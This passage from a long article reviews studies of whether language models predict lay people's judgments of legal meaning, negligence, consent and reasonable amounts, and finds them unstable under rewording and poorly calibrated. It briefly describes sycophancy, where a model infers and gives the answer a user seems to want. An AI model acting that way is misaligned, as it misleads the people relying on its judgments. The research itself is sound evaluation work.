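| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
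| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Options: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Options: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

Models would produce much of this pattern if they favored "yes" and "A" whatever the question. A program that always gave those answers would be counted as answering "covered" for five of the wordings and "not covered" for the other four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split 5–4 on 129 of the 138 vignettes. Even for the Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the share of "covered" judgments shifted by about 45 percentage points when the question changed from whether they agreed that John was covered to whether they agreed that he was not.

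GPT-4's judgments were mostly stable across the nine wordings. All nine agreed on only five of the 138 vignettes, but at least seven agreed on 125. After the researchers removed the four most troublesome wordings, GPT-4 gave the same judgment under all five remaining wordings on 92 vignettes, or two-thirds of them. On the other third, an ordinary rewording could still change the result.

Consistency can also be worthless, because a model may give the same answer whatever the vignette. With the same four wordings removed, the smallest Llama model without instruction tuning gave the same answer under every remaining wording for 109 vignettes, more than GPT-4 did. But when asked simply whether the person was covered, it said yes for all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare six of the 15 models to stopped clocks because each gave the same answer to at least 127 vignettes.

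### From a probability to a share of people

To compare the models with people, the researchers needed to turn token probabilities into a prediction of how many people would say "covered". They subtracted the probability of "not covered" from the probability of "covered" and assumed that a perfect model would follow the line

share = 0.5 × difference + 0.5

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, "no" 20% and all other tokens 10%. The difference between "yes" and "no" is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so the predicted share of people who will say that the policy covers the claim is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 = 0.75, or 75%. A difference of 1 predicts that everyone will say so, and a difference of −1 predicts that nobody will.

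The researchers used R² to measure how well a straight line through each model's results fitted the human answers. R² is 1 if the line predicts every share exactly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average share each time. They also calculated how often the prediction fell on the same side as the human majority. The table gives these figures for some of the models, each with the wording that worked best for it.

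| Model | R² | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama 70B, not instruction-tuned | 0.25 | 69% |
| Always answering "covered" | – | 61% |

GPT-4's answers clearly reflect something about how people read the policies, since they did much better than a program that always answered "covered". However, the 83% is a best case, because the researchers chose the wording after seeing the results and used the human answers to set the point at which a difference counted as "covered". For GPT-4 that point was −0.25, so some claims counted as "covered" even though GPT-4 leaned toward "no". A judge who read only GPT-4's yes or no answer would not have that correction.

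GPT-4 also didn't follow the ideal line. The slope and cutoff that Purushothama and colleagues report imply a much flatter one, roughly

share = 0.26 × difference + 0.57

On this line, the predicted share of people who say "covered" is 83% at a difference of 1 and 31% at a difference of −1. So when GPT-4 put nearly all its probability on "not covered", about three in ten people would typically still say the policy covered the claim. A court that took such a probability as a sign of public agreement would greatly overestimate how much people agree.

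On the other hand, 100% agreement is not a realistic target. With 30 answers per vignette, an evenly divided question has a typical sampling error of about 9 percentage points, so a second group of 30 people would sometimes produce a different majority. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may come from this sampling error. The best comparison would be how often a second group of people matched the first, but the study doesn't include that figure.

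The study's most striking wrong answer may also be partly due to the question. Belinda, a sculptor, fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored "covered", with a difference of 0.85, but only 17% of people agreed. Many of the others probably thought that paint isn't water. But the prompt told GPT-4 to consider how ordinary speakers understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house surely is one. The survey asked people only whether the policy covered the claim.

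### What the test leaves open

Most of the 15 models were small or had little training after the initial stage of text prediction, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The researchers chose such models to test the argument that exposure to an enormous amount of text is enough to make a model a good guide to ordinary meaning. Judge Newsom had relied on that argument in *Snell*. The results are strong evidence against it, but much weaker evidence about the chatbots that judges use now.

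The researchers also ended the prompt with a cue such as "Final answer is:", which forced a short answer and prevented the models from explaining or qualifying their judgments. They acknowledge that this may have distorted some answers and that their results could underestimate what models can do. In a manual check of one model's 1,242 responses, the first token nearly always matched the full answer, so misread answers probably don't explain the instability.

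Some of the wordings would confuse people too. For example, anyone might have trouble saying whether they disagree that John is not covered. The human participants never had to answer that question, so the study cannot show how much less stable the models were than people. Reversing "yes or no" to "no or yes" is a fairer test, and it caused far fewer contradictions.

The vignettes and human answers appeared in 2023, so every model except GPT-2 may have seen them in training, which could have made the models look better than they are. The vignettes are also invented, deal only with insurance, and may not be typical of real disputes.

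### Decided cases and newer models

Eric Martínez took questions from real American cases in which courts had ruled on ordinary or plain meaning, and put them to judges, lawyers, lay people and language models. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where lay people had a clear majority view. This is very close to the result from the insurance vignettes, even though the questions and methods were different.

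The two groups of researchers draw opposite conclusions from these similar figures. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, finds that models predict how people would read a text as accurately as judges who invoke the canons of interpretation, but no more accurately. On that view, a model is at least as good as the existing method. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning of its errors.

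Both points can be true, because a model that is only as accurate as a judge may still help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 of every 68 cases, or 94%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time, so the judge learns nothing from the model. Shared mistakes are quite possible, since models learn from judicial opinions and from the dictionaries that judges consult.

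The most useful evidence on newer models comes from *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider. They collected new human answers to questions based on the insurance vignettes and tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, with and without reasoning. According to a summary by Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly stable answers when the wording changed, but they still did not match people's answers well.

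This result weakens the hope that better models will solve both problems together. A reasoning model may give consistent answers because it recognizes that "covered" and "not not covered" mean the same thing, yet still not read the policy as a typical policyholder would. It might reason more like a lawyer than an ordinary reader, and a test of stability would not reveal that. No published comparison with lay readers of legal texts appears to include the leading models released in late 2026.

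Supporters of using models are more optimistic about the evidence overall. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites several recent papers, including Kruse's, as showing that models can accurately simulate human answers to legal tasks. It also criticizes Choi's study of 2,000 paraphrases for reporting how much the answers varied but not how often the final verdict changed. The insurance study did report this for its own questions, and found that the verdict changed often.

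*Generative Gap Filling* also argues that because researchers can measure a model's uncertainty, lawyers and judges can decide when to trust it. The insurance study supports this only in part. GPT-4's probabilities carried information about public disagreement, but the researchers needed human answers to work out what those probabilities meant. A court would need similar data for its own kind of question, which would reduce the savings from using a model instead of a survey.

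### What people say about words

Even a model trained on billions of ordinary sentences may not use them as Newsom expected. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that judges should not ask chatbots directly about meaning. They reject the assumptions that training data reflects natural language use, that developers optimize chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, that chatbots can accurately summarize patterns in their training data, and that chatbots are less biased than traditional tools.

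The third assumption is the most important for direct queries. When someone asks a model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", it produces a likely continuation of the question. It has no count of how people used the word in its training text, and it does not go back to that text to answer. Questions about meaning usually appear near dictionary definitions, encyclopedia entries and discussions of correct usage, so the answer will tend to resemble those. Purushothama and colleagues argue that a plausible answer probably draws on what people say about language rather than on how they use it.

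How people describe a word's meaning can differ from how they use the word. People who write about the word "fruit" often point out that a tomato is one, but the same people would be surprised to find tomatoes in a fruit salad. A model that repeated their descriptions would poorly describe their ordinary use of the word. In *Snell*, ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" closely followed Wikipedia's, which is consistent with the model repeating such descriptions.

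The argument is about where an answer probably comes from, so it doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Dictionary definitions are often accurate, and people's comments about words are some evidence of how they understand them. Purushothama and colleagues accept that a model could be a cheap and reliable tool if it accurately combined ordinary people's opinions about meaning. Experiments like theirs can test whether it does. But the argument does mean that the size of a chatbot's training data is little reason to trust its answers before anyone has tested them.

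Waldon and colleagues think models are better used as partners in argument. A judge could ask a model for considerations that both sides have overlooked, then assess them independently. The quality of an argument about sentence structure doesn't depend on who suggests it, but a chatbot's claim that most people use a word in a certain way is only as reliable as the evidence behind it.

### Can anyone check the answer?

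Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert focus on that evidence in *Artificial Meaning?*, an article in the *Florida Law Review*. They argue that a chatbot's output is not empirical evidence of meaning, and that its interpretations are less transparent, less replicable and less generalizable than the results of a corpus search. Lee's colleagues could check the passages he counted in *Rasabout*, but a chatbot's claim about common usage doesn't come with passages to check. If a judge asks for examples, the model may write new ones.

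A post on The Volokh Conspiracy makes a similar objection to *Snell*. Newsom described models as mapping the probabilities of how ordinary people use words, but his opinion contains no such probabilities. The post adds that the percentages in Engel and McAdams's study measure how likely GPT was to say yes. Other researchers can repeat that measurement, but it describes only GPT until someone compares it with people's answers.

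Engel and McAdams accept that GPT is a black box and that a corpus is more transparent, but argue that people can trust a system they can't inspect if it performs well against a benchmark. People can see that the program AlphaZero wins at chess without understanding how it chooses its moves. Like Newsom, Engel and McAdams add that dictionaries are opaque too.

The chess comparison is right that a track record would count as proof, but such a record is harder to build for judgments of ordinary meaning. Every chess game ends with a result that adds to the program's record. A court that asks about "landscaping" usually has no survey to show whether the model was right, and success with "vehicle" doesn't guarantee success with another word. A corpus search is easier to check because anyone can read the passages, but they can still lead to the wrong answer. In Tobia's experiments, people who relied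 on corpus evidence were often wrong about whether an airplane is a vehicle.

### When readers disagree

Sometimes a legal text has no single ordinary reading. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) define "ambiguity collapse" as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. The concept covers both words with distinct meanings and words with uncertain boundaries, such as "tall". The paper analyzes the concept and its risks but does not measure how often collapse occurs.

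A model's answer can omit other interpretations, as when a chatbot defines "privacy" as control over personal data and leaves out freedom from surveillance. It can also fail to show that a case is borderline. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to decide which library books depicted "sex acts", because a state law banned such books. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a book like the Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no from the model would not show this.

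Even if a model's probabilities exactly matched the division among the public, its answer at a temperature of zero would be the same whether the public split 55–45 or 95–5. That could change the result in an insurance case, where ambiguity favors the policyholder. If 55% of readers thought that the policy did not cover the claim, the model would answer "not covered," and its answer would not show the disagreement that might entitle the policyholder to win.

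Waldon and other researchers first used the insurance vignettes in a 2023 study. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the study found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, overestimated how much people agreed with one another. The error was smaller when the researchers gave the model a few worked examples first. On questions about reasonableness, Patel and colleagues found a related tendency for models' answers to vary less than people's.

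Judges also have to settle ambiguous terms in order to decide cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model's choice differs from a judge's in several ways. One system can settle the same term for a huge number of users, and its confident prose can make an answer seem final, whereas a colleague's opinion would invite discussion. A court also gives reasons under its own name, and the losing party can appeal. These differences shrink if the judge treats the model's answer as one piece of evidence and explains the decision independently. But the judge still needs to know that a second reading exists, which a single confident answer doesn't reveal.

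Models do not always collapse competing readings into a single answer. Bard hedged about the trampoline in *Snell*, and a judge can ask any chatbot to set out the competing readings. A list of readings would show that the text is open to argument, but not whether the public divides 50–50 or 95–5 between them. Engel and McAdams had the most success when they asked how many people would say yes, but they could tell that the answers were roughly right only because Tobia had already put the question to people.

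## Do models weigh conduct as lay people do?

People weigh several facts against each other when they decide whether a company took reasonable care, or whether a deceived customer consented to a purchase. A model could agree with them about what counts as a vehicle and still weigh those facts differently. Arbel tested this by repeating three published experiments on lay judgment with language models in place of the participants. Eight models available in 2025, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, produced nearly 10,000 judgments. Arbel concludes that the models have absorbed the way ordinary people reason, even where it departs from what law textbooks teach. The models reproduced the main patterns, but their ratings were often far from people's, and it is much less clear where they learned those patterns.

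### Model sessions as experimental subjects

Asking a model to define negligence, or to decide *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, mostly tests its memory. New cases avoid that problem, but the model may give the answer the user seems to want, a tendency called sycophancy. For example, if a prompt describes a common precaution and a rare one side by side, the model can infer that the difference is supposed to matter.

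Arbel treats each model session as a participant in a randomized controlled trial. The researcher randomly assigns each session one version of a case, then compares the average answers between versions. Separate sessions share no memory, so one session's answer can't influence another's.

The test is whether changing a fact shifts the models' judgments in the same direction as people's. If people rate a company as more negligent for omitting a precaution that most companies take, a model passes when its average negligence rating also rises by more than chance would explain, even if its ratings differ from theirs.

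Arbel ran each experiment with and without persona prompts, which describe a person and instruct the model to simulate that person's knowledge, values and beliefs instead of using its own. One persona is Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democrat, has a high school education, owns her home and has an IQ of 102. Arbel uses personas to make the model answer less like an expert assistant and to add some of the variety found among real participants.

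### Common practice and cost

Jaeger (2021) ran the first experiment, reported in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*. Ninety-nine Americans recruited online acted as jurors in four short negligence cases. In one case, Dolman Transportation bought ordinary trucks to haul chemicals, and a man was burned in an accident that trucks with reinforced sides would have prevented.

Jaeger varied the share of people in Dolman's position who would have bought the reinforced trucks (10% or 90%) and how much more these trucks cost than ordinary ones ($25,000 or $75,000). Participants also learned that the reinforced trucks would save society an expected $50,000. Under the Hand formula, only the second of these facts affects the outcome, so Dolman was negligent at $25,000 but not at $75,000.

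Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the two answers into what he calls a 21-point scale. A verdict of "not negligent" scored 10 minus the confidence rating, and "negligent" scored 11 plus the confidence rating, so higher scores mean more negligence.

The average score was 15.25 when 90% would have taken the precaution and 10.27 when 10% would have, a difference of 4.98 points. Cost made a difference of 1.11 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.134). In a second experiment with 111 people, Jaeger made the gap between costs and savings much wider, and cost still had no effect.

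Arbel gave the cases to seven models, with 99 personas each. The table shows how much each fact raised the average negligence score.

| | Precaution is common | Precaution is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| People, first experiment | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| People, second experiment | 3.02 | −0.18 |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 |

Both people and models gave common practice more weight than cost. With personas, this was true of every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the relative weights differed considerably. In the first experiment, the effect of common practice was about 4.5 times that of cost for people, 2.2 times for models with personas, and only 1.3 times for models without personas, which came fairly close to treating the two facts as equally important.

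The comparison also depends on how much the researcher varies each fact. A change from 10% to 90% is large, but the cost of the trucks varies only from half to one and a half times what they would save. Jaeger's second experiment addressed this problem for human participants. Arbel used the first experiment as the benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether the models' ranking would stay the same with a bigger difference in cost.

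Arbel suggests two explanations for the models' greater sensitivity to cost. The models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or people may care slightly about cost and Jaeger's sample may have been too small to detect the effect. The second experiment makes the sample-size explanation less likely. Averaged over all 210 participants in the two experiments, the effect of cost was only about 0.4 points.

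However, people do consider cost in other circumstances. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), reports five experiments with 1,046 participants who received no information about common practice. In four of the five, participants rated the defendant as more negligent when the precaution was worth its cost. Jaeger thinks the information about common practice may have outweighed cost in his earlier study. So the ranking that Arbel's models reproduced may apply only when people know what others do.

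In the newer experiments, participants also gave the probability of harm more weight than the Hand formula does. In one, a farmer chose a cheaper farming method, and a landslide destroyed his neighbor's barn. The safer method would have cost either $90 or $9,000 more, and the risk of a landslide was either 0.6% or 60%. The higher risk raised the average negligence rating from 4.41 to 5.82 on an eight-point scale, whether or not the safer method was worth its cost. The effect remained in another experiment, in which Jaeger did the arithmetic for participants and told them which method a cost-benefit analysis favored. A good extension of Arbel's study would be to test whether models also give probability this extra weight.

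### Why the models' effects were larger

Arbel suspects that training on human preferences distorts the size of the models' responses. The scale could also contribute, because it combines verdict and confidence into one score. A person who changes a verdict from "not negligent" to "negligent", with a confidence of 3 each time, moves from 7 to 14, while a model that makes the same change with a confidence of 8 moves from 2 to 19. Models tend to report high confidence, so the same change of verdict could move their scores much further. The score alone doesn't show whether a model changes its verdict more often or is just more confident.

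Another possible reason is that people disagree about what matters. If half of them raised their ratings by 10 points when a precaution was common and the other half didn't change theirs, the average would rise by 5. If a model raised its rating by 10 in every session, the average would rise by 10. People did differ in Jaeger's first experiment, where only 19 of the 99 participants consistently followed common practice in their verdicts and five consistently followed cost. Even when the precaution was rare and not worth its cost, 42% of participants found the defendant negligent for omitting it.

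A comparison of 10% with 90% also can't show how judgments change between those percentages. In a third experiment, Jaeger told 60 people that 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 90% of others would have taken the precaution. Their negligence ratings rose fairly steadily with the percentage. A model that ignored common practice below 50% and reversed its verdict at 50% would still pass Arbel's test, but its answers would be very different from lay people's in a case where 30% of companies took the precaution.

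### A lie about reward points

The second experiment was about consent. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) reported that many people, perhaps most, think someone who agrees because of a lie has still consented. This conflicts with the standard legal view that deception invalidates consent. The finding held across five studies and more than two dozen scenarios involving sex, medicine, contracts, research and police searches.

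Arbel repeated one of the contract scenarios. A customer wants reward points for a trip and cares little about the product, which he plans to give to charity. In one version, the clerk tells him that he is buying a bicycle when it is a camera. Sommers calls this an essential lie because it concerns what the product is. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but falsely says that the purchase earns points. This is a material lie because it concerns something the customer cares about. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the customer had consented and how much the lie mattered to him.

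| | Essential lie | Material lie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much it mattered, people | 5.46 | 6.31 | 0.85 |
| How much it mattered, models | 5.00 | 6.41 | 1.40 |
| Consent, people | 3.68 | 4.72 | 1.04 |
| Consent, models | 2.08 | 2.42 | 0.35 |

People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he consented more when the clerk told that lie. Arbel calls this a paradox, since one might expect a lie that matters more to undermine consent more. The models, which were given personas here, showed the same pattern on average. Seven of the eight gave higher consent ratings after the lie about points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings barely changed.

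On the consent scale, which has a midpoint of 4, people leaned slightly toward saying that the customer consented despite the lie about points, but the models' average of 2.42 was a fairly clear no. The models therefore reproduced the difference between the two lies but not, in this scenario, Sommers's broader finding that people often see consent despite deception. Arbel speculates that developers' safety training makes models reluctant to recognize consent in such cases. A judge who asked these models whether ordinary people would think the customer had consented could easily get the wrong answer.

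*State v. Ramsey*, a 1989 Iowa case that Sommers discusses, shows why this could matter. Carl Ramsey persuaded a truck driver to take him to a party. There was no party, and Ramsey planned to attack the driver and steal his vehicle. The charges against him included kidnapping, which in Iowa requires moving a person without consent. The state's supreme court held that moving someone by deception was kidnapping, just as moving them by force was. Sommers argues that lay people would not see the two as the same offense. Models with a strong tendency to find no consent after any deception would probably reach the same result as the court, so they would be poor evidence of whether the statute gave an ordinary reader fair notice.

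### A fee in the fine print

The third experiment measured the ratings themselves and compared models with both lay people and lawyers. It came from Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020), which studies consumers who sign contracts without reading them. In the scenario Arbel used, a seller promises a customer that there will be no fees, but the fine print allows a charge of $2.99 each time the company processes a payment. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the customer had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that lay people were more likely than people with legal training to think that such customers had consented and that courts would hold them to the written terms.

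All eight models Arbel tested rated enforceability highest, consent second and fairness lowest. Lay people and lawyers both gave the same order, so the ranking cannot show which group the models resemble.

To find out, Arbel treated each set of three average ratings as a point in space and measured the distance from each model to the two groups:

distance = √((difference in consent)² + (difference in fairness)² + (difference in enforceability)²)

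Of the eight models, five were closer to lay people and three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to lawyers. If each model had been equally likely to be closer to either group, five or more would have been closer to lay people 36% of the time. The split is therefore almost no evidence that models in general are closer to lay people than to lawyers.

The separate ratings are also mixed. The models were close to lay people on enforceability and about midway between the two groups on consent, but they rated fairness significantly lower than lay people did. Persona prompts moved six of the eight models closer to lay people, typically by about a third of a point on each question. This improvement is useful, but it means that part of the resemblance came from the prompt.

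Arbel's article is also unclear about who the lawyers were. The main text describes them as legally trained people from Harvard and Yale Law Schools, while a footnote refers to clerks working in California courts. These groups might well judge a consumer contract differently, and Arbel's claim that models sound less like elite lawyers depends on which group supplied the benchmark.

No model consistently came closest to lay people's judgments. Mistral Medium was closest to the human results in the negligence experiment, but its ratings in the fine-print experiment were closer to the lawyers'. Grok-4-Fast was the best match on consent. A court therefore couldn't choose the best model for a new question based on how models did on an earlier one.

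### Did the models learn from lay people?

Arbel's evidence for lay reasoning is that the models departed from legal doctrine. Textbooks emphasize costs and benefits in negligence, so a model that merely repeated them should give more weight to cost than to common practice. Arbel argues that such a model should also treat the lie that matters more as more damaging to consent. Since the models did the opposite, Arbel infers that they learned from how people discuss carelessness and consent in everyday life.

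But legal texts also contain both patterns. Common practice counts in court as evidence of reasonable care, so a lawyer might also judge a company harshly for omitting a precaution that 90% of others take. On consent, Arbel cites in a footnote the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, under which consent is ineffective if it results from a lie about the essential character of the conduct. Sommers quotes an Arizona sexual assault statute that covers victims deceived about "the nature of the act." A model could learn from such texts that consent is especially undermined by lies about what something is. To tell whether the models' patterns are distinctively lay, researchers would need to put the negligence and consent questions to lawyers as well.

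The models may have learned the patterns more directly, from the experiments themselves. Jaeger and Sommers both printed their cases in appendices, and Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) released a working-paper version of their article through Harvard. These articles all explain the results as well as the questions, and they appeared years before the models Arbel tested.

Random assignment does not solve this problem. If a model has already learned that people care more about common practice than cost, it can apply that lesson to the one case it receives, without seeing the answers from other sessions. Arbel accepts that this kind of leakage is possible. The models clearly didn't just recall the published numbers, because their consent ratings were much too low and their response to cost was much too high. But the direction of a finding is easier to learn than its exact size, and the main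 test measured direction.

The wording of the cases could also have influenced the answers. Each of Jaeger's cases ended by stating how many others would have taken the precaution and whether it was worth the cost. Anyone who reads that 90% of companies bought the safer trucks can guess that this is supposed to count against the defendant. Separate sessions prevent a model from comparing the two versions, but they don't remove that hint. People received the same hint, so it may affect the human results too.

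New cases would be a better test, provided that researchers put them to people and models before publishing either set of answers. Jaeger's landslide experiments could also work for any model whose training ended before they were published. Researchers could make the test harder by drawing on Sommers's *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), which compared two ways of identifying what people consider essential to an action and found that only one predicted their judgments about consent. A model that had learned only that lies about something essential matter more might miss that distinction.

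People's writing also may not reveal how they judge. In the landslide experiment with two levels of risk, participants said that the severity of the harm had influenced them most and the cost of the precaution least. Yet cost clearly affected their ratings, and they rated the farmer as less negligent when the potential loss was larger, because the risk was lower in those cases. Jaeger concludes that people are not fully aware of what drives their judgments. A model trained on their explanations might therefore not learn how they actually judge.

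### How many subjects are there?

The experiments ran thousands of sessions, so their estimates are very precise. If common practice had no effect on the models' negligence ratings, the chance of a difference as large as Arbel found would be about 3 in 10²⁰¹. This is overwhelming evidence that these seven models respond to common practice in these four cases, but it does not make the result more likely to hold for other models or other kinds of negligence.

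Sessions of one model are not independent in the way that 99 people are, and neither were the ten answers that Newsom collected from each model in *Deleon*. Personas add variety, but the answers still depend on the model's prediction of how a 61-year-old homeowner with Mary Alvarez's politics would think. If that prediction is wrong, running the persona a thousand times will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

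For a claim about language models in general, each model is a better unit to count than each session. Arbel does this in the consent experiment, where seven of eight models moved in the same direction as people. If each model were equally likely to move either way, the probability of seven or more matches would be

(8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 9/256, or about 3.5%

This meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, but only because it counts matches in one direction. If seven or more in either direction would have been worth reporting, the probability is 7%. The calculation also treats the models as independent, although they learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than these figures imply.

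The experiments also used few scenarios, with four in the negligence experiment and one in each of the other two. Twenty new scenarios would reveal more about whether models share lay people's view of consent than another 20,000 sessions about the camera and the reward points.

### Simulated survey participants

Arbel's experiments belong to a field called silicon sampling, which uses model outputs in place of human survey answers. Arbel reviews much of this work. Dillion and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between models' moral judgments and people's. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) reproduced classic experiments on bargaining and obedience with models. Mei and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries and could not statistically distinguish its behavior and personality traits from those of a randomly chosen person.

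These impressive results are weaker evidence for use in court than they may seem. A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If people rated three acts 4, 5 and 6 and a model rated them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the model gave low ratings to acts that people mostly accepted. The consent ratings in Arbel's experiment had a similar problem. Also, a model whose answers resemble those of one plausible person may not reproduce the range of opinion among a thousand people.

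The same review also covers Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who reported that models' average answers to eleven sociological questions were close to the public's, but that the models predicted the distribution of answers poorly. Patel and colleagues found the same weakness, but Kruse's vehicle simulation did not show it, so the problem may depend on the model, the prompt and the question.

The evidence on personas is mixed too. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that a model told to answer as a member of a group sometimes sounded more like outsiders imitating that group than like its members. Giving the persona a name typical of the group helped, and adding randomness reduced stereotyped answers. Hu and Collier (2024) found personas helped models express different views on questions that divide people. But Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found that many apparent matches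 between models and particular groups came from how researchers had worded the questions, and disappeared under more careful prompts.

Arbel's own comparisons show that the effects of personas can be unpredictable. In the negligence experiment, personas brought the models' response to cost closer to people's but further exaggerated their response to common practice. In the consent experiment, about 73% of the models' ratings of how much the material lie mattered were at the top of the scale without personas, compared with 42% with them.

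### From a direction to a decision

Arbel acknowledges that models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than at estimating how much it matters. That ability is enough for some purposes. A regulator choosing between two warning labels could ask which one simulated consumers notice more, then test that label on real people. A lawyer with little money could use a model to find out whether jurors are likely to care more about an industry's common practice or about the low cost of a precaution.

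A court usually has only one set of facts and has to decide whether the conduct was reasonable. Knowing that people would judge Dolman more harshly if reinforced trucks were common doesn't tell the court whether they would find it negligent. In Jaeger's first experiment, 77% of participants found the defendant negligent when the precaution was common, but when it was rare they were almost evenly divided, with 49% finding negligence.

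Some of the uses Arbel proposes require more than the direction of a difference. Arbel suggests, for example, that Judge Wood could have consulted simulated teenagers before ruling that no reasonable person would take Pepsi's offer of a fighter jet seriously. Arbel imagines a judge noting that, according to GPT-4, 68% of teenagers would see the commercial as an offer. That figure would be useful only if the model's percentages matched real teenagers' answers, and the three experiments give little reason to expect that. Comparing simulated groups might still help. If simulated teenagers took the commercial much more seriously than simulated adults did, for instance, the judge would have reason to look for better evidence about teenagers.

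Even accurate percentages might not settle a case. Lord Reed, now president of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in a 2014 case that evidence from actual bus passengers about what they would have done or foreseen would be "beside the point", because the reasonable person is a legal standard. Sommers, whose data Arbel used, warns that popular moral views can be wrong and that surveys cannot determine what the law of consent should be. But she thinks surveys help with writing jury instructions, because jurors may otherwise apply their own idea of consent instead of the legal one. Models could help draft such instructions if their answers reproduced jurors' misunderstandings, but in the consent experiment they mostly did not.

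### When the model plays the judge

Arbel asked models to answer as ordinary people, but Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o as a judge. They repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

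Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant did not. The human judges were more easily swayed by facts that are legally irrelevant, according to University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. The newspaper account it reproduces notes that this could be a sign of the judges' fallibility or of their wisdom. A judge who bends a rule for a sympathetic defendant may be biased, or may have noticed that the rule produces an unjust result. Posner has since argued in a public lecture that models are unlikely to replace human judges soon, as reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

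A model that follows precedent strictly and ignores sympathy, as GPT-4o did, may be a good judge by some standards but a poor substitute for jurors. The two studies used different models and very different cases, so they don't prove that the assigned role explains the difference. But Arbel's comparisons also suggest that the role matters. Without personas, the models put more weight on the cost of precautions, in line with the Hand formula, and their ratings of the hidden fee were further from those of lay people. A judge who asks a chatbot whether someone acted reasonably, without specifying whose view to give, may therefore get an answer closer to a lawyer's than to a juror's.

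A stronger test would give the same negligence case to real lay people and to one model in both roles, and vary how sympathetic the defendant seems. If sympathy affected the lay people's judgments but not those of the model's lay personas, the personas would be changing how the model talks more than how it weighs the facts.

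## Whose norms do the models' answers carry?

A question about what is "reasonable" usually has no single correct answer, so any answer depends on someone's norms. To compare the norms in models' answers with the public's, Patel and colleagues asked both models and 500 people recruited online for numbers. They listed 25 quantities that matter in law, including Tobia's thirteen. About half the participants gave the reasonable amount of each, and the others gave the ideal amount.

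The researchers then asked 26 models from six companies the "reasonable" questions, repeating each question 20 times per model. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3. The researchers instructed both people and models to judge the "legally reasonable" quantity, as if for a legal purpose, and told the models to give only a number, without reasoning.

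### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

Patel and colleagues compared people's answers with the models' answers using three statistical tests. One of them, the Brown–Forsythe test, compares how far the answers in each group spread from that group's middle answer. The spread differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Kruse used on the vehicle survey, finds the cutoff at which the groups' answers differ most. For the hourly fee a charity should pay its lawyers, the share of answers at or below the cutoff was 75 percentage points higher for people than for models. The distributions differed significantly on 23 questions.

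The Brunner–Munzel test estimates how often a randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human answer, counting a tie as half. A result of 50% means that neither group tends to give higher answers. The result was 94% for the number of days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation. Results differed significantly from 50% on 19 questions.

These counts overstate how much the models differ from people. Most questions had more than 200 human answers and about 500 model answers, so even small differences could be statistically significant. The tests also treat 20 runs of one model as 20 separate respondents. Only four of the 19 differences in direction were large, meaning that the model's answer would be higher than a person's at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well overall.

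Several of the remaining differences concern the power of governments and companies over individuals. The table gives the median answers to some of these questions.

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
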